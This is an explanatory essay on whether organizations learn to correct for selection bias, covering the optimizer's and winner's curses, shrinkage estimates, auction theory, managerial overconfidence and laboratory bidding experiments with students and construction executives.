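# Do organizations learn to correct for selection bias once it is pointed out to them?

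## What selection bias is and how to tell whether an organization has corrected for it

Selection bias, in choosing among investments, is the overestimate that arises when an option is chosen because its estimate was high. An oil company ranks drilling sites by forecast yield, a drug company ranks compounds by early trial results, an AI laboratory ranks versions of a model by test score, and each chooses the top option. Every estimate contains some error, and the top option probably ranks first partly because its error made it look better than it is. It therefore tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if nobody has lied and the estimation method is right on average.

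Three petroleum engineers, Capen, Clapp and Campbell, warned the oil industry about this bias in 1971, and similar warnings later reached corporate acquirers and drug developers. Organizations that keep overestimating should lose out to competitors, but overconfidence, an excessive trust in one's own estimates, could lead them to continue anyway. It is hard to tell whether an organization has learned to correct for the bias, because its results can improve for other reasons.

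### Why the best of several honest estimates is too high

Suppose a company is weighing ten projects. The true values of such projects average $100 million with a standard deviation of $10 million, so about two-thirds are worth between $90 million and $110 million. The company cannot see these values, so its analysts estimate each one. Over many projects, their errors average zero, with a standard deviation of $20 million.

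The estimates vary more than the true values do, because they contain both the real differences and the errors. When these two parts are independent, their variances (squared standard deviations) add, so the estimates have a variance of 10² + 20² = 500 and a standard deviation of 22.4. For bell-shaped distributions, the highest of ten estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, according to a table by the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler that Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. Multiplying 1.54 by 22.4 gives 34.4, so the highest estimate averages about 134.

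The project behind the estimate is worth about 107. Real differences account for only 100 of the 500 units of variance, so one-fifth of the 34.4 (6.9) is quality and the other 27.5 is luck. A company that budgets on the estimate will get about a fifth less than it expected.

It has still chosen sensibly, since 107 is more than the 100 it would get from a random pick. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the decision is fine but the forecast attached to it is too optimistic.

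This result does not depend on bell curves, and Ben-Haim proves it in two steps. The chosen project has the highest estimate, so its estimate is at least as high as the truly best project's, while its true value is no higher. The chosen project's estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the truly best project's estimate exceeds its own. Because the analysts are unbiased, the truly best project's excess averages zero, so the chosen project's excess averages zero or more.

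The size of the gap depends on how many options the company compares and how noisy the estimates are. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a formula that yields the 27.5 directly, and the same arithmetic produces the other rows below. In every row, the true values have an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10.

| Projects compared | Noise in each estimate | Average best estimate | Average true value behind it | Gap |
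|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 112.6 | 102.5 | 10.1 |
| 5 | 20 | 126.0 | 105.2 | 20.8 |
| 10 | 10 | 121.8 | 110.9 | 10.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 134.4 | 106.9 | 27.5 |
| 10 | 40 | 163.4 | 103.7 | 59.7 |

The gap shrinks when the best project is far ahead of the rest, because the company then usually picks it on merit. This helps less than Smith and Winkler first thought. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation of noise apart, they originally put the average disappointment at 0.22 standard deviations. They raised the figure to 0.54 in a correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007) after a consultant found an error in their simulation.

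The other is shared error. If every project's forecast rests on the same oil price, a wrong price raises or lowers all the forecasts together and does not make any one project more likely to be selected. The price error remains in the selected project's forecast, but selection has not added to it.

### The correction

The remedy is shrinkage, which pulls a noisy estimate toward the average of comparable cases, and pulls harder when the noise is larger:

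weight = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

corrected estimate = average + weight × (estimate − average)

In the example, the weight is 100 / (100 + 400) = 0.2, so the corrected estimate is 100 + 0.2 × 34.4 = 106.9, which is the true value found above.

In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) recommended this kind of adjustment, which they called "disciplined skepticism". It is Bayesian, meaning that it combines a new estimate with existing knowledge about cases of that type.

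The formula does not include the number of projects because that number has already affected the top estimate, raising it to 134, and shrinkage is applied to that estimate. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* that a company needs no further allowance for selection when it tests many different ideas and its assumptions about their average and spread are right. The exception is when a company tests a single idea repeatedly and counts only the runs that came out well. The analyst then has to model the selection itself.

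When all the estimates are equally noisy, shrinkage lowers the forecasts but doesn't change their ranking. If some are noisier than others, it can also change which project the company should choose. An estimate of 134 with noise of 20 shrinks to 107, while an estimate of 120 with noise of 10 shrinks only to 110, so the company should take the second project even though its original estimate was lower.

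A company can forecast the value of its chosen project perfectly and still miss the best project. The best of the ten projects is worth 115 on average, but the company picks one worth 107. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this difference regret and distinguish it from forecast error. In their simulations of business experiments, no single correction was best for every purpose, and the raw estimates did best at picking the winner. When the estimates are equally noisy, only better information reduces regret.

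The formula needs an average and a spread for "comparable cases". Ben-Haim asks where these would come from, and readers raised the same doubt in the comments under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online introduction to the subject. A company with a long record of similar decisions can use its own history. Mudd and colleagues at Meta, which runs thousands of randomized tests of product changes, estimate the spread from past tests. They took 167 tests that Meta had repeated on fresh samples and checked how well each first result predicted the second. The average error, in thousandths, was 1.280 for the raw results and 1.121 after ordinary shrinkage. Ordinary shrinkage had lowered the estimates for some real winners too much, and a version that shrinks extreme results less cut the error to 1.012. That is a worthwhile improvement of 21 percent over the raw results, and part of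 the remaining error is noise in the repeat runs. An acquirer that buys one company every few years, each unlike the last, has much less to estimate from.

### Bidding against rivals and choosing from one's own list

The 1971 warning was about auctions, where the same arithmetic does more damage. In a common-value auction, such as one for drilling rights, the item is worth the same to every bidder, but their estimates of its value differ. Suppose a tract is worth exactly 100 and ten companies estimate its value, each with noise of 20. The highest estimate averages 131, so if every company bids its estimate, the winner overpays by an average of 31. As Arbuzov points out, many evaluators are judging one item here, whereas in project selection one evaluator judges many. With only one item, a higher estimate cannot reflect a better item, so the whole 31 is error. *On Competitive Bidding*, published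 in *Operations Research*, put the engineers' claim into a formal model and found that it held well beyond oil leases.

The winner's curse is the loss or disappointment of a winning bidder who did not allow for the fact that the highest bid tends to come from an overestimate. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes two versions. In the harsher one, the bidder pays more for an oil tract than it is worth and loses money. In the milder one, the tract is worth less than the company's expert estimated, and the winner may still make a profit, but less than it planned.

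The optimizer's curse is Smith and Winkler's term for the same disappointment when a single decision maker, with no rivals, picks the option it has estimated highest. *A Note on the Apparent Bias of Net Revenue Estimates* (Brown, 1974) had already described it in capital budgeting, the process by which companies decide which investments to fund. Companies drop the projects with low estimates, so the estimates for the projects they adopt look too optimistic afterwards. Some researchers use the terms loosely, and both Berman and colleagues and Mudd and colleagues write "winner's curse" for a company choosing among its own experiments.

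The selection effect underlies both curses. It is the gap between what one should expect an option to be worth before and after learning that it was selected. Careful choosers face this effect too, but they avoid the curse by allowing for it in advance.

Correcting for this bias is harder in an auction. A company choosing among its own projects can see all ten estimates, but a bidder sees only its own and has to work out what winning would imply about the others. That depends on the number of bidders. In the example above, the highest estimate averages 111 with two bidders and 131 with ten. With more rivals, a bidder should therefore discount its estimate more, but it must also offer more to win, and Thaler notes that finding the best bid is not trivial.

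Cautious bidders also win fewer auctions. Arbuzov calculates that a bidder with a perfect estimate, facing nine rivals who bid their raw estimates, wins about one auction in five hundred, because all nine rivals have to estimate too low.

### Three tests of learning

An organization has fully learned to correct for selection bias if it knows about the bias, has changed what it does, and later gets results that match its forecasts. It can meet any one of these conditions without meeting the others.

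Knowledge means that the people who make the estimates or the decisions can describe the problem and see that it applies to them. A published warning is weak evidence that they can. In *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006), Smith and Winkler cite both Brown and the 1971 paper, but they still judged that decision analysts and management scientists did not properly understand the effect. Gelman and two co-authors independently worked out a version of it and published it a year later. By his count, that paper has been cited three times since.

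An organization can change what it does without understanding selection bias. Thaler describes laboratory auctions in which the lowest bid won, as it does for construction contracts, so the mistake to avoid was bidding too low. Students lost money, and managers from construction firms did no better, although their firms regularly bid for contracts. The experimenters attributed this to the managers having learned rules of thumb that worked only in their own trade.

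An organization that corrects for selection bias deliberately lowers its estimates, bids or forecasts to allow for the selection effect. The pattern of these reductions is better evidence of a correction than their size. A company may cut all its forecasts by a tenth because the economy looks weak, or because its managers like to beat their targets. One that has understood the problem cuts more where the estimates are noisier and, in an auction, also where there are more rivals. In the table above, the right deduction for the best of ten projects rises from 11 to 60 as the noise rises from 10 to 40. A held-out test, one that played no part in the choice, corrects for the bias without a formula, because its errors did not affect which option was chosen. Meta's repeat runs were tests of this kind.

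An organization passes the test if outcomes for the options it chose match its forecasts on average. Individual forecasts will still miss, and in the worked example even a perfectly corrected forecast is typically off by about 9. But the misses should no longer lean toward disappointment. Profit is a poor substitute for this comparison, because a profitable company can still suffer Thaler's milder curse. A shortfall also does not prove that anyone distorted the forecasts deliberately. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have attributed cost overruns and lower-than-forecast passenger numbers on large transport projects to deliberate misrepresentation by the developers. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) shows that selection alone can produce the same pattern from unbiased forecasts, though this does not rule out misrepresentation.

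### Other reasons results improve

Suppose half the firms in an industry overbid by 30 percent and the other half bid correctly. If the overbidders go bankrupt, the average overbid falls from 15 percent to zero, even though no firm has changed how it bids. This is one form of market discipline, the pressure from losses, investors, takeover or bankruptcy that changes or removes organizations that keep overestimating. The outcome may be as good for the industry as learning, but the surviving firms haven't learned anything, and new firms can start overbidding again. Only a study that follows the same organizations over time can distinguish learning from the removal of overbidders.

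A change in the environment can also shrink the gap, even if the company still takes its raw estimates at face value. In the worked example, if better surveys halve the noise from 20 to 10, the gap drops from 27.5 to 10.9. Rising prices can have a similar effect. Crude oil rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, as Thaler notes, and this raised the returns on leases that companies had bought years before, when nobody could have foreseen the increase.

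The measure of results may also be faulty. Thaler compares two studies of the same offshore leases, one that found an average loss and one that found a profit. The studies used different discount rates (the rate at which money that arrives later is marked down) and differed in several other assumptions. Records of completed purchases also overrepresent bidders who do not correct for selection bias, because those who do win less often.

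Selection bias can also distort the evidence on whether organizations learn. A researcher who chooses companies because their forecasts failed badly is partly selecting for bad luck. Those companies' next forecasts will probably be more accurate whether or not anyone warns them, so a fair before-and-after comparison needs companies chosen for some other reason, or a similar group that received no warning.

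## Reasons to expect correction and reasons to expect none

Economic theory gives good reasons to expect organizations to correct for selection bias, but research on how managers make decisions gives good reasons to expect no correction. They make different predictions about bids, profits and forecasts.

### The case for correction

Managers who keep overpaying have a reason to find out why. If they don't, shareholders can replace them, or another investor can buy the company and run it differently.

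The economist Michael Jensen argued that managers with more cash than they can invest profitably often spend the excess on unprofitable ventures instead of paying it out to shareholders, and that takeovers discipline them. *The Value of Corporate Takeovers* (1991) gives anecdotal evidence that some buyers target companies with poor acquisition records. Its example is James Goldsmith, who tried to take over the tire maker Goodyear in 1986 and said he would sell its petroleum division.

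Equilibrium theory goes further and assumes that bidders allow for selection from the start. In an equilibrium, no bidder could do better by changing its own bidding while the others kept theirs. Robert Wilson worked out such an equilibrium for common-value auctions in 1977, and Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber extended it in 1982. Kagel and Levin (2001), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, present a version that is easy to put into numbers. Suppose every bidder's estimate falls within $20 million of a tract's true value, and all errors in that range are equally likely. In equilibrium, each bidder offers about $20 million less than its estimate. Part of this discount allows for selection, and the rest is profit:

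allowance for selection = 20 × (bidders − 1) / (bidders + 1)

profit margin = 20 × 2 / (bidders + 1)

With four bidders, the highest estimate is too high by an average of $12 million, so $12 million of the discount prevents a loss and the other $8 million is profit. With seven bidders, $15 million prevents a loss and $5 million is profit. The total discount barely changes because competition reduces the profit margin by about as much as the allowance for selection grows. In auctions like this one, a researcher can't tell from the bids alone whether a company is allowing for the number of its rivals, but the winners' profits are more informative.

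Many economists doubted the petroleum engineers' warning because it implied that oil companies had repeated the same mistake for years. Thaler quotes two auction theorists who objected that such claims come close to violating basic notions of rationality. He replies that economists have assumed rationality without demonstrating it. He observes that a theorist may struggle for a long time to reach a new result and then build a model in which every bidder already understands it.

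### The case against correction

Roll (1986), in *The Hubris Hypothesis of Corporate Takeovers*, argued that takeovers can happen because managers trust their own valuations too much. A company values a target and bids only if its valuation exceeds the market price. Suppose the market price is right, at 100, and the company's valuations are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 20. Half of them fall below 100 and lead to no bid. The other half average 116, so the company is prepared to overpay by 16 on average, even with no rival bidder. A manager who trusted the market price would not bid without a specific reason, such as savings from combining the two businesses. Roll concluded that the studies available to him did not convincingly contradict this account, which is weaker than showing that hubris causes takeovers.

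Good past results can add to managers' overconfidence. Thaler cites a finding that successful bidders had beaten the stock market by 14.3 percent over a 460-day period ending shortly before the merger. He suspects that some managers mistake a run of good luck for skill and expect to greatly improve any company they buy.

*Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) offers a reason why managers trust their estimates. Decision makers tend to take an "inside view", in which they treat each problem as unique, neglect past statistics and forecast from the plan in front of them. An outside view starts from how similar cases turned out. Shrinkage requires the same information, so a manager who believes that a project has no comparable cases has no average to shrink its estimate toward.

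Knowing the statistics may not be enough either. In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman recalls working on a school textbook with a team that discovered how badly similar projects had gone. The team debated this for a few minutes and carried on as if nothing had happened. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it. Drawing on experience rather than measurement, Kahneman, Lovallo and Sibony report that awareness of biases has done little to improve business decisions. They put more hope in changing how an organization reviews its decisions.

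Managers can also be too cautious about risk. Kahneman and Lovallo think this happens because people judge each gamble separately and forget that gains and losses partly cancel out over many gambles. A company could therefore bid about the right amount because its caution happens to offset its optimism. *The Positive Role of Overconfidence and Optimism in Investment Policy* (2014) shows that shareholders may even benefit from the optimism. In its model, rational but risk-averse managers postpone investments for longer than shareholders would like, while overconfident managers underestimate the risk and are less likely to wait. But the model is about when to invest, so it doesn't imply that shareholders benefit when a company pays an inflated price.

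### Bidders who adjust only partly

Bidders may also partly understand the problem. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models a bidder who correctly predicts how often rivals will make each bid but underestimates how much those bids depend on what the rivals know. The size of this mistake, χ (chi), ranges from 0 for a bidder who fully allows for selection to 1 for one who ignores it.

Their simplest example is a used car priced at $1,000. The car is equally likely to be worthless or to be worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The seller knows which it is and will sell at that price only if the car is worthless, so a rational buyer refuses. A buyer with a χ of 1 thinks the seller's willingness to sell reveals nothing and values the car at $1,500. Other buyers value it at χ times $1,500, so anyone with a χ above two-thirds buys it. A buyer with a χ of one-half correctly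 refuses to pay $1,000, but would buy the same worthless car at $600.

Partial adjustment can also go unnoticed in auctions. The table applies Eyster and Rabin's formula to the auction described above, where estimates fall within $20 million of the true value. All bidders in a given auction have the same χ, and amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Bidders | Allowance needed for selection | Winner's average profit, χ = 0 | Winner's average profit, χ = 0.5 | Winner's average profit, χ = 1 |
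|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 4 | 12.0 | 8.0 | 3.0 | −2.0 |
| 7 | 15.0 | 5.0 | −2.1 | −9.3 |
| 10 | 16.4 | 3.6 | −4.4 | −12.4 |

Bidders with a χ of 0.5 make money against three rivals but lose money against six, even though they reason the same way in both cases. Eyster and Rabin prove that, under fairly general conditions, any χ above zero produces losses once there are enough bidders. A company that has always faced two or three rivals may therefore have a good record and still be unprepared for an auction with many bidders.

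Experience seems to reduce the mistake without removing it. Eyster and Rabin estimated χ from a laboratory auction in which two bidders each knew one of the two parts of an item's value exactly. The estimate was 1.48 for inexperienced bidders, which is above the model's maximum and reflects other errors too. It was 0.63 for bidders who had taken part in 25 auctions. Overconfidence in private information can't explain these results, because each bidder's information was exact.

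Crawford and Iriberri (2007), in *Level-k Auctions*, instead attribute the winner's curse to people's initial responses to an unfamiliar game. An error of that kind might fade with practice. Eyster and Rabin describe how the error in their account could last. If bidders can look up past bids but not what the winners' purchases proved to be worth, they could learn to predict their rivals' bids very well and still learn nothing about selection.

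### Why companies may not learn from losses

To learn about selection bias from a loss, a company has to see the loss, compare it with the original forecast and trace the gap to how it chose among its options. The first difficulty is delay. Thaler cites a calculation, published in 1983, of the returns on 1,223 Gulf of Mexico leases that the government issued between 1954 and 1969. By 1983, many of the people who had set the bids had probably moved on. A company also learns little from a single result, because 62 percent of those leases were dry and a dry hole may follow a sensible bid.

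A company also sees results only for the options it chose. Some of the projects it rejected would have beaten their forecasts, but it never carried them out. Analysts whose estimates are right on average therefore cannot cite those results when the chosen project falls short, and managers may conclude that the analysts are too optimistic about everything.

Even the gap for the chosen project can disappear from the records if managers revise the budget as bad news comes in and then compare the result with the latest version. A company also needs records of many decisions, because one shortfall may be bad luck. McKinsey's *Beating the odds in market entry* says that companies often fail to learn from history because they look only at the decision at hand, and it advises them to collect at least five similar past decisions. Five cases can expose a wildly optimistic forecast, but they are too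 few to shrink forecasts accurately, because an estimate of the spread from five cases is typically off by about a third.

The people who write the forecasts may want them high. Lovallo and Kahneman (2003) blamed failed ventures on executives' optimism, and Flyvbjerg (2003) replied that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. A crude correction can make this inflation worse. If head office cuts every forecast by 20 percent, a sponsor who first adds 25 percent ends up with the original figure, and an honest sponsor loses funding.

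Disappointment also has many plausible explanations. In 1984, the organization researchers Harrison and March described a disappointment much like the optimizer's curse, which they called "postdecision surprise". Thaler illustrates it with a university department hiring a professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its hire will be, but the more likely the hire is to fall short of expectations. The department may well blame the professor. Similarly, when a project disappoints, a company can blame poor execution and replace the project's leader, which does nothing to lower the next forecast.

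In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler suggest that disappointment may also make decision makers skeptical of analysis in general. That skepticism would hurt a company, since even noisy estimates help it choose better projects.

### The position of one company that corrects

Suppose one company overcomes all these obstacles and its rivals do not. Thaler considers what the petroleum engineers could have done with their discovery. If their company had lowered its bids, it would have won very few leases, and it might have done best not to bid at all. It could have let its rivals win and bet against their shares, but oil prices then soared and oil shares rose too. The remaining option was to warn its rivals, as the engineers did. If every company believes the warning and bids less, they all gain at the seller's expense.

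Lower bids after a warning about the winner's curse are not proof of learning, and the warning itself is open to suspicion. Kagel and Levin point out that talk of the curse could help companies coordinate on lower bids, as a cartel would. Thaler describes something similar in baseball. A 1980 study concluded that teams overpaid for free agents, the players who can sign with any team, and the owners seem to have agreed and responded by colluding. In the 1986–87 off-season, no team bid for Jack Morris, perhaps the American League's best pitcher of the decade.

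A company can still profit from correcting its bids when its rivals don't, if the rivals' mistakes are moderate. Thaler cites a study of 18 companies and consortia that often bid for offshore leases. The researchers examined how each would have done if it had scaled all its bids up or down while its rivals' bids stayed the same. Twelve of the 18 would have earned more by bidding less.

The owners of such a company may have to wait a long time for the rivals' losses to become clear. Suppose one tract in five yields $500 million and the others yield nothing, so that a tract is worth $100 million on average. A rival pays $131 million for each, the average winning bid when ten companies bid their raw estimates. It loses $31 million per tract on average, but results for single tracts have a standard deviation of $200 million. The rival has to buy about 170 tracts before its expected average loss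 is twice the standard error. At 20 tracts a year, that takes more than eight years, plus the time to drill the last ones. Anything that affects all the tracts, such as the price of oil, lengthens the wait.

In the meantime, the company that corrects has far fewer leases than its rivals. Its owners can't yet tell good judgment from timidity, and they may replace its managers before the evidence comes in. If production figures are public, the owners can shorten the wait by following the tracts that the company lost. Ten rivals who each buy 20 tracts a year provide 170 results from less than one year of sales, so the owners then have to wait mainly for the drilling.

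### Improvement without learning

New companies limit how far bankruptcies alone can improve an industry's bids. Take the earlier example, in which half the companies overbid by 30 percent, but suppose that each year only 20 percent of the overbidders fail and 5 percent of the others leave for unrelated reasons. New companies replace them, and half of the newcomers overbid. The share of overbidders gradually falls from 50 percent to 20 percent, where as many overbidders arrive as fail, and the average overbid falls from 15 percent to 6 percent. The average overbid rises again if failures become rarer, perhaps because a rising oil price rescues the overbidders.

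Market discipline may also remove the wrong companies. An overbidder with large cash reserves or one lucky find can survive for years, while a careful bidder may close because it wins too few auctions. If the two groups leave at the same rate, their exits do not improve the average bid.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

The explanations differ in what they predict about the gap between forecasts and results for the options that companies choose.

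| Explanation | Before a warning | Industry average after a warning | The same company over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies already correct | No gap on average | No change | No change |
| Companies learn | Results fall short | Gap narrows | Gap narrows |
| Companies stay overconfident or adjust only partly | Results fall short | Little change | Little change |
| Overbidders leave | Results fall short | Gap narrows, with or without a warning | Little change |

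A published warning is a useful test because it should have no effect on companies that already correct for selection bias. If companies learn from their own results, those that get results quickly and often should correct sooner than those that wait a decade for a few.

In auctions, researchers can compare winners' profits at different numbers of bidders. If companies correct fully, profits shrink as bidders are added but stay above zero, whereas if they correct only partly, profits turn into losses. But Kagel and Levin mention that companies may have allowed correctly for the number of rivals they expected and then met more. Losses on unexpectedly crowded tracts are therefore weak evidence of a mistake, much weaker than losses in sales that everyone knew would be crowded.

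Overconfidence and partial adjustment are harder to tell apart, since both lead to overpayment. Roll's overconfident acquirer overpays even when no one else is bidding, while partial adjustment leads to overpayment only when rivals or sellers have relevant information of their own. Roll predicted that when an acquirer announced a deal, its share price would fall, the target's would rise, and their combined value would drop slightly because of the cost of the transaction.

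A company's internal forecasts can help distinguish learning from collusion. Colluding companies lower their bids but have no reason to expect less from the tracts they win. A company that has learned about selection bias lowers its bids and also budgets for less than its original estimate.

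## Laboratory auctions: what students, builders and repeat bidders learned

In a laboratory auction, the experimenters know what the item is worth, so nobody can dispute whether the winner overpaid. Bidders can take part in dozens of auctions in an afternoon and see each result within minutes, whereas an oil company may wait years to find out what a tract contains. If people can learn about selection bias from their losses, they should learn fastest in a laboratory.

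### Jars of coins

*I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports the first experiment to demonstrate the winner's curse, which used 419 MBA students in 12 classes at Boston University. Each class took part in four sealed-bid auctions for jars of pennies, nickels, or paper clips assigned a value of a few cents each. Every jar was worth $8.00, but the students did not know this. The winner received the jar's value minus the winning bid. The students also estimated each jar's value, with a $2 prize for the closest estimate. They knew how many people they were bidding against, which ranged from 3 to 25.

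The average winning bid for a jar worth $8 was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. This happened even though the students' estimates averaged only $5.13, which should have made overpaying unlikely. If the jars had been worth that average estimate, the loss would have been $4.88.

The typical student bid cautiously, well below their own estimate, but did not win. Bids also barely responded to the two things that matter most for a correction. They did not change significantly with the number of rivals, and a student whose range of plausible values was a dollar wider bid only about three cents less.

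The experiment shows that people start out with this problem, but it provides little evidence about learning, because the students saw no results until all four auctions were over. Kagel and Levin add that a few extremely high bids had a large effect on the average winning bid. In a real market, such bidders might soon learn from their losses or be forced out.

### An auction with a known break-even bid

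Kagel and Levin designed auctions that gave bidders a chance to learn. They drew the item's value at random from a wide range, then gave each bidder a private estimate that was equally likely to fall anywhere within a known distance of the true value. Bidders started with a cash balance and had to stop if they lost it all. After every auction, they saw all the bids and estimates, the true value and the winner's profit or loss.

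The allowance for selection follows the formula given earlier for drilling tracts, with e in place of $20 million. The formula comes from the spacing of the estimates, which fall in a range from e below the true value to e above it. If there are n of them, they divide the range into n + 1 gaps, which average 2e/(n + 1) each. The highest estimate is on average one gap below the top of the range, so it exceeds the true value by e − 2e/(n + 1), which simplifies to e(n − 1)/(n + 1). A bidder who has the highest estimate, x, should therefore expect the item to be worth:

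expected value = x − e × (n − 1) / (n + 1)

The cut is 60 percent of e with four bidders and 75 percent with seven, and anyone who regularly cuts less can expect to lose money.

Bidders also had an easy way to avoid losses. The item could never be worth less than x − e, so bidding that amount was safe, and the experimenters calculated it for each bidder and showed it to them. Because it was also very close to the equilibrium bid, bidders could have done well just by bidding it.

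### Novices and experienced bidders

Kagel and Levin expected the winner's curse to be short-lived once bidders had real money at stake and saw their results. They later wrote that this forecast "could not have been more wrong". Across 11 sessions with novices, who had already been through two or three practice rounds, winners lost an average of $2.57 per auction over the first nine auctions, while equilibrium bidding would have earned them $1.90. Winners made a profit in only 17 percent of the auctions, and about 40 percent of the bidders went bankrupt. Overbidding was widespread, with 59 percent of all bids and 82 percent of winning bids above the break-even level.

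Bidders who returned for more sessions did better. The amounts in the table are dollars per auction. The value of e varied between experiments, so how profits compare with equilibrium matters more than their size.

| Bidders | Winner's average profit | Profit in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Novices, first nine auctions | −2.57 | 1.90 |
| Some experience, 3–4 bidders | 4.32 | 7.48 |
| Some experience, 6–7 bidders | −0.54 | 4.82 |
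| Very experienced, 4 bidders | 3.37 | 6.77 |
| Very experienced, 7 bidders | 0.76 | 3.86 |

The second and third rows show that bidders with some experience made good profits in small groups but roughly broke even in larger ones (the loss of $0.54 is too small to distinguish from zero). The share of winning bids above the break-even level rose from 19 percent in small groups to 54 percent in larger ones. Someone who understood why winners overpay would have made a larger allowance for it in a larger group, but these bidders raised their bids when they faced more rivals.

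Kagel and Levin concluded that the bidders had learned by trial and error how much to bid in small groups, without understanding why. Partial adjustment would produce the same pattern, so the profits alone cannot show exactly how the bidders were thinking, but under either explanation they did not fully understand the principle.

A second test supports this reading. In some auctions, the experimenters announced the lowest private estimate before anyone bid. Bidders who fully allow for selection have already assumed that everyone else's estimate is lower than their own. Most of them learn from the announcement that the other estimates are not as low as they had assumed, so prices should rise. Bidders who have not allowed for selection learn that their own estimate may be much too high, so prices should fall. In groups of six or seven, the announcement should in theory have raised the seller's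 revenue by $1.78 per auction, but it reduced revenue by $1.79.

### Gambling with the experimenters' money

In 1991, the economists Hansen and Lott suggested that the overbidding might have been rational. Bidders could lose no more than their cash balance, so someone with little money left could bid high, keep any profit and leave the experimenters to cover most of any loss. A company close to bankruptcy has the same incentive.

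Kagel and Levin replied that their bidders were rarely so short of money. They simulated auctions with e at $30 and found that even a bidder with a balance of $4.50 would not gain by bidding above equilibrium. Of their 50 bidders, 48 always had at least that much. The gamble should also be most attractive against few rivals, because a higher bid then does more to raise the chance of winning, but the overbidding was worst in large groups.

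Other researchers changed the experiment. Lind and Plott ran the auctions alongside others in which the participants were sure to make money, so hardly anyone could go bankrupt, and largely confirmed the original results. Cox, Dinkin and Smith reset the balances before each auction to a level that made bankruptcy impossible. This made no significant difference overall, but it led experienced bidders to bid higher, the opposite of what Hansen and Lott predicted. However, the experimenters paid out on only a few of those auctions, so the bidders may have taken them less seriously.

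A taste for risk does not explain the overbidding either. In *Risk Aversion and the Winner's Curse*, Holt and Sherman (2000) devised an auction in which two bidders each see one part of the prize's value. The equilibrium bid does not depend on the bidders' attitudes to risk, yet bidders still overpaid.

### Who comes back for a second session

Some of the improvement with experience may also reflect selection rather than learning, because novices who go bankrupt or earn little are less likely to return. In an earlier experiment by Garvin and Kagel, the most aggressive bidders were the most likely to decline an invitation to a second session.

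Casari, Ham and Kagel (2006), in *Selection Bias, Demographic Effects and Ability Effects in Common Value Auction Experiments*, tried to separate learning from dropping out. Their students took part in two sessions about a week apart, with six bidders in each auction. The researchers gave randomly chosen students extra starting cash to see how people bid when they had enough money to survive their early mistakes. They also varied the reward for returning. One group received its $20 attendance fee and half of its first week's earnings only after finishing the second session.

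The results showed that individuals learned more within the first session than earlier studies had suggested, including those who began by overbidding the most. Earlier researchers had missed some of this learning because many of the worst bidders went bankrupt before they could improve. Women, for example, overbid more than men at first, but those with enough cash had caught up by the end of the session. Most of the apparent improvement between the two sessions, however, occurred because better bidders were more likely to return, so earlier studies had probably overstated how much individuals learned from one session to the next.

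Students with below-median college entrance test scores still overbid on average in the second session, despite their experience. Economics and business students did worse than students of other subjects in both sessions, which gives some reason to doubt that a business education protects people from this mistake.

The experiment is a small-scale version of the problem with judging an industry by its surviving firms. It also shows a drawback of market discipline, since bankruptcy can remove bidders who would soon have learned. Casari and colleagues connect this with European rules on public contracts, which aim to limit bankruptcies among contractors and help them build expertise.

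### Hints, feedback and presentation

Bidders can learn from other people's losses as well as their own. Garvin and Kagel found that their bidders responded to the losses they would have made if they had applied their usual bidding rule to the winner's estimate. Bidders can only do this if they see that estimate. Companies can sometimes look up what a rival bid, but they rarely know what the rival thought the item was worth.

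Showing bidders more about their rivals during the auction also helps. In an English auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and everyone can see when the others drop out. With seven novices and an e of $12, the winner lost an average of $1.80 in English auctions, compared with $3.75 in sealed-bid ones. Experienced bidders did better, and their bids fitted a simple rule of averaging their own estimate with those the dropouts seemed to have had. Bidders can follow this rule without understanding selection, and it gives almost the same result as equilibrium bidding.

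Kagel and Levin report that experience in sealed-bid auctions improved people's results in English auctions, because bidding cautiously was useful in both. Experience in English auctions did not help with sealed bids, because the rule bidders had learned relied on watching others drop out, which they could no longer do.

Kagel and Levin tried a less direct hint, telling novices that one bidder in each auction knew the item's exact value. They thought this might make the others wary, as people are with used-car dealers, but the others bid about as high as novices in ordinary auctions. In nine auctions with seven bidders and an e of $6, the less-informed bidders won every auction and lost an average of $3.68.

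A newer experiment suggests that the form of the uncertainty strongly affects how people bid. In *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022), some participants bid for an item of uncertain value, as in a standard auction. Others knew what the item would be worth if it paid off but not how likely that was, like a collector bidding on a painting that may be a forgery. The items were equivalent, yet the first group tended to bid more than even a naive bidder should, while the second tended to bid less than the equilibrium amount. A general eagerness to win doesn't explain the difference, because it would have raised bids in both groups. The second group's caution doesn't prove that its members understood the problem either, since they bid too little.

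None of these experiments directly tests the effect of a warning. Harrison and List adapted the usual instructions for a later experiment, and their version illustrates what bidders are typically told. It explains that a bid above the highest possible value is certain to lose money, but not that the winner's estimate will probably be too high. The laboratory evidence is therefore mainly about whether people discover the problem through their losses, which is harder than applying a correction that somebody has explained.

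### Construction executives

Students may be poor stand-ins for professionals. Dyer, Kagel and Levin (1989) compared the two groups in *A Comparison of Naive and Experienced Bidders in Common Value Offer Auctions*. Bidders competed to supply something at an unknown cost and the lowest bid won, so they needed to add a margin to their estimates. The professionals were construction executives from Houston-area companies who averaged more than 20 years in the industry, and they did no better than the students.

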